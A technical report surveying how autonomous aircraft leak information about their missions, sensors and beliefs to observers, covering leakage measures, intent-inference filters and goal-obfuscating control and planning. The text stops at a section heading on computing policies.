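# Information leakage from autonomous aircraft: what sensing, behaviour, transmissions and learned models reveal, and how to detect and limit it

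## What an autonomous aircraft can give away, and how leakage is counted

An autonomous aircraft leaks information when outsiders can learn about its mission, sensors or software by observing its flight path, radio transmissions, reactions to other aircraft or, if it comes down, its hardware. Part of the research on this leakage comes from robotics and control engineering, where researchers usually ask how quickly an observer can tell where a vehicle is heading. Much of the mathematics comes from computer security, particularly quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input.

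In this report, the platform is the aircraft whose information needs protecting, and the observer is the party trying to learn that information. A passive observer only watches, while an active one also provokes responses. A secret is any quantity the platform's operator wants to keep from the observer. Leakage is the amount by which the observer's uncertainty about a secret falls because of what it observes, normally measured in bits.

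### The secrets on board

Suppose that, on a single surveillance flight, an unmanned aircraft sets out to photograph one of four sites and return, through airspace where an opponent has radars, radio receivers and people on the ground. Its software follows the layout that *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes for self-driving cars and extends to drones. Perception software turns measurements from satellite navigation, cameras, radar and similar sensors into an estimate of where the aircraft is and what surrounds it. Planning software turns that estimate into a trajectory, and control software keeps the aircraft on it.

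The most obvious secret an autonomous aircraft can give away is its goal. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) describes the goal by the centre and radius of the region the aircraft must reach, and the arrival time. An opponent who has worked out where the aircraft is going may therefore still not know when it will arrive.

An autonomous aircraft can also reveal how accurate its sensors are, meaning how often they miss an object that is there or report one that is not. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020) addresses how to estimate these error rates remotely, from an autonomous system's actions alone. An opponent who succeeds can predict what the system will do next and take defensive measures, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences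 and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives as the motive for such estimation. The aircraft can also reveal its current beliefs, such as its estimate of whether a vehicle is under the trees. An opponent who knows where the vehicle is may be able to tell from the aircraft's manoeuvres whether the aircraft has detected it. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* (2019) derives a way to reconstruct such beliefs after the fact from the observed actions and the true sequence of states.

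The sensing objectives behind the individual manoeuvres are secrets too. Engineers usually write them as a utility function, which scores each outcome and trades, for instance, sharper images against fuel or exposure to radar. If any part of the software was trained on examples, the training data and the model weights (the numbers that training produced) are also secrets. Training data may record earlier flights, and a copy of the weights would let an opponent run the software.

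Some of these secrets stay valuable longer than others. The goal loses most of its value once the aircraft arrives. Sensor error rates and model weights are probably common to every aircraft of the type, so a single leak can compromise a whole fleet.

### Four kinds of observer

What an observer can learn depends on what reaches it, on what it knew already and on whether it can try again.

| Observer | What it sees | What it knows beforehand | What it can repeat |
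|---|---|---|---|
| Movement tracker (passive) | Noisy positions over time | The terrain, the plausible goals, how such aircraft usually fly | Nothing at will; each flight supplies one path |
| Radio interceptor (passive) | The timing, length, strength and bearing of transmissions | Standard radio formats, recordings of earlier flights | Its analysis of a recording, but not the flight |
| Prober (active) | The platform's reactions to a signal or a decoy | Exactly what stimulus it presented | The stimulus, while the platform stays in range |
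| Recoverer of the wreck (active) | Circuits, memory, perhaps a working model | Published documentation for standard parts | Any test on a part that still works |

A prober has an advantage because it knows the true value of what the sensor is estimating. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, considers a drone that flies in front of an adaptive radar. The drone's operator knows the drone's true position, sees a noisy version of the radar's response, and combines the two to infer the radar's estimate of that position. A surveillance platform has the radar's role, because it senses and reacts to a decoy whose true state the opponent knows. A prober can also choose each stimulus based on the last reaction. Computer security researchers have studied this kind of adaptive attacker in general, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*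 computes the attacker's best finite series of queries by working backwards from the last one.

The most delicate assumptions are in the column on prior knowledge, where they are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues assume an observer who already knows the general form of the aircraft's steering law and a limit on how far gusts can push it off course. In *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019), the observer starts with a list of possible missions that includes the true one. A real opponent may know more or less than this, and the platform has no obvious way to find out, so any leakage figure is specific to the assumed observer. Wang and colleagues' aircraft uses an internal model of the observer as a proxy for the risk, and they leave open how it could check that model against a real observer's beliefs.

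### Beliefs, filters and policies

A belief is a probability distribution over the things an agent does not know. Let the four sites be A, B, C and D, and let the movement tracker begin with a probability of 0.25 on each. It then sees the platform turn north at a river. Suppose that a flight to A makes this turn with probability 0.7, and a flight to any of the others with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief: multiply the old probability of each goal by the probability of the evidence under that goal, then rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols,

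p(goal | turn) = p(turn | goal) × p(goal) / p(turn).

The products are 0.175 for A and 0.025 for each of the other three, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each product by that sum gives a belief of 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each of the others.

A Bayesian filter applies the rule again whenever a new measurement arrives. A second turn with the same probabilities, independent of the first once the goal is fixed, would raise the tracker's belief in A from 0.7 to about 0.94. *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy, 2019) says that the filter "maps a sequence of noisy observations to a sequence of posterior distributions", where a posterior is the belief after the evidence. If the unknown quantity can change between measurements, the filter first predicts the change and then uses the new measurement to correct the prediction. The Kalman filter is the special case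 for linear motion and bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, where a mean and a covariance describe the whole belief. A particle filter handles other cases by keeping many weighted guesses and raising the weight of those that fit the data.

An autonomous aircraft uses a filter to estimate the state of its surroundings, so an observer may have to estimate that estimate. In Krishnamurthy's model, the true state produces a noisy measurement, which the sensing system uses to update its belief. That belief determines an action, which the observer sees with added noise. The observer uses an inverse filter to estimate the belief from the actions. If the sensor's accuracy is also unknown, the observer has to estimate it from the same actions.

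A policy is a rule that maps what an agent knows or believes to what it does. The rule may involve chance, and it may be learned through training. The standard setting for studying policies is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hibbard and colleagues define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a table of probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the present state and the action. They also label the states so that they can express missions in logic. For the surveillance flight, a state might be a map square and the remaining fuel, and an action might be a choice of heading, with an uncertain result because of the wind. When the aircraft cannot fully observe its state, engineers use a partially observable MDP, in which the policy acts on a belief about that state.

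The policy determines where leakage can occur. The tracker can learn about the goal from the aircraft's choice of heading only in states where the policy's probabilities for the headings differ among the four goals.

### Measures of leakage

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a belief that gives probability p to each possibility, the entropy H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possibilities. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) describes it as the average number of yes-or-no questions an adversary must ask to identify the secret. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits, since two such questions identify the right one. The belief of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 1.36 bits, with 0.36 from the first term and about 1.00 from the other three. The turn at the river therefore leaked about 0.64 bits.

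That figure is for one observation. Before take-off nobody knows which turn the tracker will see, so the relevant quantity is the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains after an observation, averaged over all possible observations. Entropy minus conditional entropy is the mutual information between the secret and the observation. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) reports a converging consensus on defining leakage by comparing the uncertainty before an observation with the uncertainty after it. Mutual information is the version of this definition that uses Shannon's entropy. Suppose the aircraft could instead make three other turns, which point to B, C and D exactly as this one points to A. Every turn then leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is again 0.64 bits.

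Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the sum of p log₂(p/q), where p comes from the first distribution and q from the second, and swapping the two generally changes the result. The divergence of the new belief from the old one measures how much the evidence changed the observer's belief. It is 0.64 bits in the example, and its average over all observations equals the mutual information. Published figures need care because papers compare different pairs of distributions. Wang and colleagues measure the divergence from the true intent to the observer's estimate and call it "information leakage", although a larger value means that the estimate is further from the truth. Their controller therefore tries to keep it above a threshold.

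Mutual information can obscure large differences in how easily an attacker can guess a secret, a weakness that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith pointed out and several later works take up. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) recounts his comparison of two programs with very similar entropy. The first reveals its entire secret one time in eight, while the second always reveals the same few bits and nothing about the rest. An attacker with a single guess would much prefer the first program.

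Two types of aircraft can leak the same amount of information on average but differ in how often an observer can guess their goal. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of 1,024 map squares, so identifying it takes 10 bits. Aircraft of the first type fly straight to the goal on one flight in ten and otherwise follow a path that is the same for every goal. Aircraft of the second type reveal on every flight which half of the map contains the goal, and nothing more. Both types leak an average of 1 bit per flight, but an observer allowed one guess names the right square about 10 per cent of the time for the first type and 0.2 per cent for the second.

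Min-entropy leakage captures this difference. It is the base-two logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the chance that the observer's best single guess is correct, with that chance averaged over the possible observations. By this measure, the first type of aircraft leaks about 6.7 bits and the second leaks 1. In the four-goal example, the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.25 to 0.7, which is a leakage of 1.49 bits, more than twice the Shannon figure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) sensibly matches mutual information to channels that are used many times and min-entropy leakage to adversaries who receive one output or a few.

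The appropriate measure depends on the opponent. Guessing entropy, which *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) defines as the average number of attempts needed to guess the secret, falls from 2.5 to 1.6 in the four-goal case. A generalisation called g-leakage lets the analyst specify what the observer gains from each guess. If an opponent has enough patrols to cover two of the four sites, its chance of covering the right one rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which may be the number that matters for planning. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses Fisher information, which is not measured in bits. It expresses how sharply the probability of an observation changes as an unknown parameter changes, so it suits secrets that vary continuously.

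Unlike all of these measures, differential privacy neither averages over possible observations nor depends on what the observer believed at the start. A randomised procedure satisfies it at level ε if, for any two neighbouring secrets, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. For training data, neighbours are usually two data sets that differ in one record; in the stricter local form, any two secret values count as neighbours. The turns in the four-goal example have probabilities of 0.7 or 0.1, a ratio of seven, so ε is about 1.95. A single turn therefore cannot shift the odds between two goals by more than a factor of seven, whatever the tracker believed before. Because the bound covers the worst case, it is strict. Neither type of aircraft in the map-square example satisfies it at any finite ε, since each can produce a flight that rules some squares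 out completely. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of how drones plan and share work, cites a use of the local form when drones hand computation to other machines.

### One flight and the average flight

Average leakage can hide large differences between flights. In the earlier example, the tracker now assigns a probability of 0.7 to site A. If the platform is bound for A, the probability assigned to its true destination has risen from 0.25 to 0.7, a gain of 1.49 bits on a logarithmic scale. If it is bound for another site, such as B, and the turn was misleading, that probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.1, a loss of 1.32 bits. The first case occurs seven times in ten, so the weighted average is 0.64 bits, which is the mutual information. The drop in entropy is 0.64 bits in both cases, because entropy measures the observer's confidence, whether or not the observer is right.

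Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, object to uncertainty-based definitions because attackers can make false assumptions, and a measure based only on uncertainty then gives misleading answers. Entropy can even rise as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to goal A and 0.1 to each of three other goals, then sees a turn that is seven times as likely under each of the others as under A. The observer now assigns 0.25 to all four. Measured by the drop in entropy, the turn leaked −0.64 bits, though the observer has clearly learned something.

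Average leakage is therefore the right quantity for choosing a policy or comparing designs before a mission, but a poor guide to whether a particular flight has revealed its secret. Some measures describe only the policy. In the work of Hibbard and colleagues, the observer weights each candidate mission by the probability that the platform's policy completes it, so the resulting entropy is a property of the policy rather than of any single flight. A policy can score well on this measure even if an observer who watches one particular flight from start to finish can identify the mission. When a secret stays fixed between flights, as sensor error rates do, leakage also accumulates, so a low figure per flight offers little assurance if the observer can watch fifty flights.

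### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption hides a message's content from anyone without the key. It does not hide where the aircraft flies or how it reacts to a decoy, and by itself it does not hide when a transmission was sent, how long it lasted or where it came from. According to *ZAPS* (2025), which proposes a way for drones to prove that their route is authorised without disclosing it, adversaries can infer movement from this metadata even when the messages are secure. Encryption also does not stop a legitimate recipient from learning what a message contains. Aircraft often have to share their intended paths to avoid collisions, and according to *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, these paths can reveal sensitive locations or the mission's purpose.

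The best-documented case is sixty years old. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a history that the US National Security Agency has since declassified in part, recounts an investigation in 1966 and 1967 into how North Vietnamese forces kept getting advance warning of American air operations. The investigators assumed that the enemy was probably not reading the strongest American ciphers, and looked for what American forces were giving away themselves. For the B-52 raids, one likely source was air traffic control. International agreements required flight plans, and control centres broadcast notices with the bombers' routes, altitudes and times. In December 1966 two North Vietnamese stations sent out alerts before 34 per cent of the raids, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after changes in procedure, the figures were 5 per cent and less than half an hour. (They cover only the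 two stations that American listeners had identified, so some warnings may have gone by other routes.)

The same investigation also covered reconnaissance drones. The air bases at Bien Hoa and Da Nang exchanged encrypted messages before every drone mission, and the American team could predict 18 of 24 missions from the pattern of that traffic alone.

The improvements seldom lasted. According to the NSA, an enemy that lost one source of warning would usually search until it found another, and then the surveys had to begin again.

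## Inferring the destination from the flight path

Intent inference means working out where a moving vehicle is going from noisy measurements of where it has been. Anyone with a radar or a camera can attempt it, regardless of what the aircraft encrypts. It tends to work because engineers design aircraft to converge on a goal, so if a gust pushes the aircraft off course, the controller steers it back. Wang and colleagues point out that this stability also makes the observer more certain of the destination. Disturbances that would obscure the evidence die out, leaving a regular approach to the goal.

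### How convergent flight gives away the goal

The simplest convergent controller makes speed proportional to the remaining distance:

velocity = −λ × (position − goal),

where the gain λ sets how fast the gap closes. Suppose an observer knows this rule but not the goal or the gain, and receives exact position fixes one second apart. The platform moves 10 metres between the first two fixes and 9 metres, in the same direction, between the next two. Each step is nine-tenths of the one before, so the remaining steps will be 8.1 metres, 7.29 metres and so on, which add up to 81 metres. Three fixes have located the goal exactly. With fixes good only to a metre or so, the two steps might just as well have been equal, and then the sum has no limit. The observer therefore needs many noisy fixes to find the distance to the goal, though the direction emerges sooner.

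More often the observer starts from a list of candidate destinations. Suppose there are three, A, B and C, which the observer initially considers equally likely. Each of three successive steps has probability 0.6 if the aircraft is going to A, 0.3 if to B and 0.1 if to C. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the likelihoods across the steps, which gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, then divides each by their sum to get final probabilities of about 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004.

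| Steps seen | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |

No single step is strong evidence, since each only doubles the odds of A against B, but together the three steps cut the observer's uncertainty from 1.58 bits to 0.54. An observer who initially gave B a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1 would be evenly split between A and B after the same three steps, so prior knowledge can offset this evidence. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent once the goal is fixed. A steady crosswind that the observer has not allowed for would break this assumption by biasing all three steps the same way, and would make the observer confident too early.

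### Legible motion

Robotics researchers developed this kind of inference to help people understand what a robot is about to do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. The belief in a goal G is then proportional to

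P(G) × exp(−[cost so far + least cost from here to G − least cost from the start to G]).

The quantity in square brackets is the detour the robot has made if its goal is G. If the path so far is no detour for goal A and a detour of 3 units for an equally plausible goal B, the weights are 1 and 0.05, and the belief in A is about 0.95. Dragan and Srinivasa score the legibility of a whole path by averaging the belief in the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part.

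By this measure, an efficient path can be hard to read. When two goals lie side by side, the direct path to one is almost a direct path to the other, so neither detour grows until late. To make its goal clear, a robot has to bend its path away from the wrong goal, which makes the path longer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same example of two adjacent targets. The 2013 work supports the claim that efficient flight is easy to read when the plausible goals are far enough apart, though Wang and colleagues cite it as showing more broadly that paths which minimise a task's cost function are inherently legible. A platform heading for one of several sites in the same valley may not reveal which one for most of the flight, even if its path isn't designed to hide it.

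Dragan and Srinivasa also ran an online experiment with 432 participants, using videos of a dot, a robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Participants in the legibility test stopped the video once they thought they knew which object it was. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, against 2.5 for guessing. The effect was small, which they attributed to the difficulty of finding the cost function that each observer has in mind. When they asked five people how they expected HERB to move, each gave a different answer.

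A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how far the path could depart from the direct one. Larger departures improved legibility only up to a point. At the largest departure, people who saw only the first half of the path were less confident, and more inclined to think the robot was going to neither object. An aircraft that detours to hide its destination may similarly lead a human observer to drop the list of candidate goals altogether, which protects the destination but shows that the flight is unusual.

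### A filter for intent

A short list of goals suits a robot at a table better than an aircraft that could be going anywhere. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, let the goal lie anywhere in a region. The intent again consists of the goal area's centre, its radius r and the arrival time t. Their observer assumes that the platform follows the proportional rule given earlier, disturbed by gusts that change its velocity by at most d, with the gain

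λ = max{2d/r, (1/t) ln(2R/r)},

where R is the largest possible initial distance. The logarithmic term shrinks the initial distance to half the goal radius by the arrival time. The term 2d/r keeps the error that gusts can sustain within the other half. The platform is therefore inside the goal area on time, and each possible intent implies a definite speed at each place.

Each particle in the filter is one guess at the three quantities. It carries its own estimate of the platform's position, which a Kalman filter updates by formula, so the method needs random sampling only for the intent. Statisticians call this combination of sampling and exact calculation Rao-Blackwellization. With each new fix, the filter goes through a cycle:

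1. Propagation: it moves each particle's position estimate one step towards that particle's goal, at the speed its intent implies.
2. Correction: the Kalman filter shifts each estimate towards the new fix by a fraction called the gain, which is larger when the fixes are more precise.
3. Weighting: it multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood of the fix given that particle's estimate, then rescales the weights to add up to one.
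4. Resampling: if a few particles have come to hold nearly all the weight, it copies the heavy ones, discards the rest and fills the gaps with fresh random guesses.

The effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, determines when to resample. It is 1,000 when a thousand particles have equal weights, and 2 when two of them split all the weight equally.

Wang and colleagues depart from usual practice by scoring each particle after the correction has pulled its estimate towards the fix. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (Liang, Ahmad and Godsill, 2023) uses the standard method, which scores the prediction made before the fix arrived. For Gaussian noise, scoring after the correction multiplies the differences in log-likelihood between particles by one minus the Kalman gain. With a gain of 0.8, the observer gets only a fifth of the available evidence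 from each fix. A competent opponent could therefore converge faster than this filter.

The observer still has to derive an answer from the particles. Choosing the heaviest particle is unreliable because if three particles each hold about a third of the weight, the heaviest is wrong about two times in three. The weighted average may be worse, since it can fall outside the goal areas of all three. Wang and colleagues instead replace each particle with a smooth distribution around its guess and add these distributions in proportion to the weights. Their complete estimator includes every particle, while their reduced estimator includes only the heaviest ones, in a number equal to the effective sample size.

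They then take the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true intent (smoothed in the same way) to the mixture. This has no simple formula, so they derive a lower bound. For the complete estimator it is

H ≥ c − ln Sx − ln Sr − ln St,

where Sx, Sr and St measure how close the particles are to the true centre, radius and arrival time. Each is a weighted average, over the particles, of exp(−(error)²/4σ²), where σ is the precision assumed for that quantity. It equals 1 if every particle is right and approaches 0 if none is close, so the bound falls as the filter finds the goal. A further result limits how much the bounds for the two estimators can differ.

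The derivation has a gap because it adds up separate divergences for centre, radius and time. That would be correct if the estimate treated the three as independent, but a mixture generally does not, because a particle with the right centre may well have the right radius and time too. If 1 per cent of the weight is exactly on the true intent and the rest is far off in all three quantities, the true divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6, but the three logarithms add up to 13.8. The constant c, which for flight in a plane is ln σ − 0.61 with σ the precision for the centre, does not make up the difference at any realistic precision. The formula is still a reasonable score of how near the particles are to the truth, but it is not a guaranteed minimum for the divergence.

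### How quickly observers find the goal

Wang and colleagues ran 100 two-dimensional simulated flights using 1,200 particles, with goals at least 10 metres from the start and arrival times of at least 20 seconds. The divergence fell below their success threshold after an average of 3.28 seconds, with a spread of 2.28 seconds. At the end of the flight, the reduced estimator's average errors were 0.225 metres for the goal's centre, 0.264 metres for its radius and 0.729 seconds for the arrival time. The complete estimator did very slightly worse on all three.

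These conditions favour the observer. The simulated platform flew by exactly the rule the filter assumed, and by the end of a flight its position nearly gives away the destination. The success threshold, a divergence of 50, is also generous. For a single guess, misplacing the goal's centre by ten times the assumed precision is enough to produce that value. The 3.28 seconds is therefore the time needed to locate the goal roughly.

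Liang and colleagues tested a related filter on real radar tracks recorded at a demonstration near the port of Antwerp, including a survey flight by a quadcopter of about 3.5 kilograms. The filter treats the destination as an invisible leader that the aircraft follows and that can jump to a new place at any time, so the filter needs no list of possible destinations. It predicted the quadcopter's waypoints well before the aircraft reached them. The researchers also defined a hypothetical protected area near the radar. For one approaching aircraft, the estimated probability that it was heading there passed 50 per cent up to 20 to 30 seconds before it entered. In simulations with 15 metres of noise in each coordinate, the filter's typical error in locating waypoints was 14.1 metres for smoothly flying aircraft and 20.1 metres for sharply manoeuvring ones.

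An observer can also infer the aircraft's goal without knowing beforehand how strictly it avoids detours. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) applies the detour calculation at every step to estimate both together, and lets the goal change. The simulated map had 45 candidate goals, so a uniform guess gives the right one a probability of about 0.02. Over 500 tracks with changing goals, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.34, against 0.17 for a version that assumed a fixed goal and a fixed strictness. Letting the goal change with strictness still fixed gave 0.31. The method also followed a real quadrotor through several changes of goal in a room of 4.8 by 3.6 metres. Each step took less than 2 milliseconds on a desktop computer, so the computing required will not deter an opponent.

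### Steering to keep the observer uncertain

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues took the platform's side. Their platform runs a copy of the observer's filter on board and chooses each movement partly for its effect on that copy. Since the platform knows its own intent, it can calculate the divergence bound and try to keep it above a threshold. (In their results, as noted earlier, high "information leakage" means more privacy.)

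The method comes from robot safety. A control barrier function is a number that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. Here the barrier b is the divergence bound minus the threshold. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

b(next step) ≥ α × b(now),

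where α, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the safety margin one step can use up.

A particle gains weight when the platform appears near the position that particle predicted. To protect its goal, the platform therefore heads for the centre of the smallest circle (or sphere) that encloses all the particles' position estimates, which keeps the likelihoods as even as possible. In the three-goal example, the platform would look for a step whose likelihoods are about equal for A, B and C, instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

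A platform that only did this might never arrive. Wang and colleagues blend the hiding movement, with a share μ, and a movement along a reference path to the goal, with a share 1 − μ. The platform must also stay within an allowed distance of the reference path, which caps the hiding share:

μ ≤ (allowed error − largest push from a gust in one step) / (distance from the next reference point to the hiding point).

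If the allowed error is 2 metres, a gust can push the platform 0.05 metres in one step, and the two points are 10 metres apart, then μ can be at most 0.195.

### From one step to a whole flight

During a step, b can fall because a new fix shifts the weights or because resampling adds random particles, some of which may land near the truth. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the first reduction that holds with probability 1 − δ₁ and a limit on the second that holds with probability 1 − δ₂. The two sources of randomness are independent, so both limits hold with probability (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), which equals 1 − δ for the whole step.

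Mestres and colleagues extend the one-step condition to many steps. If b is at least zero now and the condition holds, b is at least zero after the step. The system therefore survives the first step with probability at least 1 − δ. Given that it has survived so far, it survives each later step with probability at least 1 − δ as well. Multiplying these gives

P(safe for all H steps) ≥ (1 − δ)^H.

A 95 per cent guarantee over 50 steps requires δ to be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1 per cent per step. Longer flights require a smaller δ. Over the 750 steps of Wang and colleagues' simulated flight, the same δ guarantees only 46 per cent, and a 95 per cent guarantee would require about 0.007 per cent per step. Mestres and colleagues also note that if the disturbances have no upper limit, the system will eventually leave the safe set whatever the controller does, so a guarantee of this kind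 can only cover a limited time.

The multiplication works only if the one-step condition holds in every safe state, because each step starts wherever the last one ended. Wang and colleagues prove the condition only for states where b is at least β, a margin that must exceed the most b can fall in one step. After one step b may be positive but less than β, and then their theorem no longer applies. Their limits on the individual losses support a weaker guarantee. If b starts at 15 and can fall by at most 3 per step, it stays at or above zero for five steps, which is half a second in their simulation.

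The limits they derive are also far too loose for their simulation, which uses β = 15. With the simulation's position noise of 0.1 metres and δ₁ set to 0.1 per cent, noise and gusts alone allow a loss of about 160 for every metre of spread among the particles' position estimates, and resampling scatters new particles over an area about 110 metres across. The theorem therefore does not cover the simulated flights, so their results are only experimental evidence.

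### Hiding against tracking

Wang and colleagues prove less about hiding and tracking together. Their theorem shows that some movement meets the privacy condition, but not that it also stays within the tracking limit. They then express both requirements as limits on μ, so a joint solution exists whenever some μ satisfies both. This is less likely when the tracking limit is tight, and there may then be no solution. They have not proved that tight tracking makes hiding impossible, which they say would need results on how fast the filter converges.

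Their privacy limit on μ also needs correcting. They give the largest loss from a new fix as μA + (1 − μ)B, where A covers noise and gusts and B depends on the distance between the reference path and the hiding point. But noise and gusts disturb the fix whatever the value of μ, and the steps of their proof lead to A + (1 − μ)B. More hiding can seem to increase the possible loss under the published formula, but always reduces it under the corrected one. Privacy therefore sets a minimum for μ, and tracking sets a maximum.

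When the two requirements conflict, the platform needs a rule for which one to give up. Wang and colleagues simulated two such rules on a 75-second flight to a goal area with a 5-metre radius. They used 2,000 particles and a divergence threshold of 5. The table gives the share of flight time during which the platform breached each requirement.

| Rule | Privacy breached | Tracking limit breached |
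|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | 7.03 ± 0.97% | 5.46 ± 1.98% |
| Tracking first | 8.24 ± 0.87% | 0% |

Putting privacy first added about 0.9 seconds of protection per flight but also about 4 seconds outside the tracking limit, which looks like a poor trade. In one pair of flights with matched gusts and noise, the privacy breaches were 6.53 and 9.07 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe the 6.53 per cent as meeting a 5 per cent target, but it exceeds that target. These percentages also don't test the many-step guarantee, which concerns flights that never leave the safe set. Breaches averaged 7 to 8 per cent with little spread, so hardly any flight can have stayed in the safe set throughout.

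The threshold is also hard to interpret. In 2025, Wang and colleagues counted the observer as successful once the divergence fell below 50, but in 2026 they count the platform as safe down to 5. Unless the two simulations assume very different precisions, a divergence between 5 and 50 could count both as success for the observer and as safety for the platform.

The most serious omission is a comparison with a platform that does not try to hide its destination, which might also have scored well. The reference path covers 53 metres in 75 seconds at a constant speed of 0.7 metres per second. The simulated observer's model assumes that speed is proportional to the remaining distance. With the values used in the simulation, the ratio of speed to distance (the gain) is never below 0.07 per second (the 2026 formula drops the factors of two). Ignoring gusts, the observer would infer from a speed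 of 0.7 metres per second that the goal is at most 10 metres ahead. Ordinary flight along the reference path would therefore mislead it for most of the journey, so we cannot tell from the results how much the hiding movements added.

### Other aircraft and other observers

The simulated platform can change to any velocity instantly. Its hiding movement is meant to reach the chosen point within one 0.1-second step, so a point 10 metres away would require a speed of 100 metres per second, before the tracking limit reduces the hiding share. A fixed-wing aircraft could carry out only some of these commands, because it has a minimum speed and a minimum turning circle. The limit on losses from resampling does not depend on how the aircraft moves, so it would also hold in a more realistic model, but the limit on losses from new fixes would need a new proof.

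The method also assumes a passive observer. An active observer could present a decoy, or block a route at a point where flights to different goals would have to take different detours. Wang and colleagues do not model how often the observer takes fixes, although more frequent fixes would give the observer more evidence between the platform's decisions.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the onboard copy of the observer resembles the real one. Even identical software would produce a different belief, because the platform does not have access to the observer's measurement errors or random particles. An observer like Yin and colleagues' does not use the proportional steering rule, and one like Liang and colleagues' would weigh the same fixes differently. As a result, a movement that evens out the likelihoods of the possible goals in the onboard filter may reveal the true goal to the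 real observer.

Designers of legible robots have a similar problem, since their planners have mostly relied on hand-made models of the observer. *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes learning the model from data, but a platform has no such data about an opponent. Real observers also use context. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots and pedestrians in hallways, lists the map and past behaviour among the factors that can shape a person's inference, though its own model uses only a set of candidate intents and the path cost. An opponent who has watched earlier flights, or who knows which sites are worth photographing, starts with a better prior than the uniform one in the on-board copy.

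A platform could hedge by running several different filters and requiring the divergence to stay high in all of them. Judging by Yin and colleagues' figures, the computing time would be manageable, but each extra filter would rule out more of the movements that the tracking limit allows.

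## Planning that keeps the mission ambiguous

The hiding movements that Wang and colleagues simulated bend a fixed reference path slightly at each step. A planner can address leakage earlier, when choosing the path. It can maximise the observer's uncertainty while requiring a minimum chance of mission success, or maximise mission performance while penalising leakage. Both approaches require a model of how the observer draws conclusions, and the published methods differ mainly in that model.

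### One mission among several

Hibbard and colleagues consider an observer who has a list of possible missions and knows the probability that the platform's policy completes each one. They write the missions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about places and times such as "be at the blue base from step 9 to step 10". A mission is a candidate if the policy completes it with at least a threshold probability, β. Under an averaging rule, the observer's belief in each candidate is its completion probability divided by the sum of the completion probabilities of all the candidates.

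In Hibbard and colleagues' introductory example, a platform must deliver supplies to site C while the observer suspects a delivery to either A or C. Suppose the policy completes the delivery to C with probability 0.9 and a delivery to A with probability 0.6. These add up to 1.5 because a single flight can visit both sites, as at least half of the flights must do here. Dividing each probability by 1.5 gives the observer's belief, which is 0.6 for C and 0.4 for A. Its entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. The result also depends on the threshold β, which they set to 0.8 in their simulations. At that value, A's probability of 0.6 would be too low for it to be a candidate, and the observer would be certain of C.

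Among the policies that complete the real mission with at least a required probability, Γ, the planner chooses the one with the highest entropy. The platform hides its mission mostly by carrying out decoy missions as well, and Γ largely determines how often it must do so. If Γ is 0.95, a decoy can look as likely as the real mission only if the platform completes both on at least 90 per cent of its flights.

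### Computing the policy

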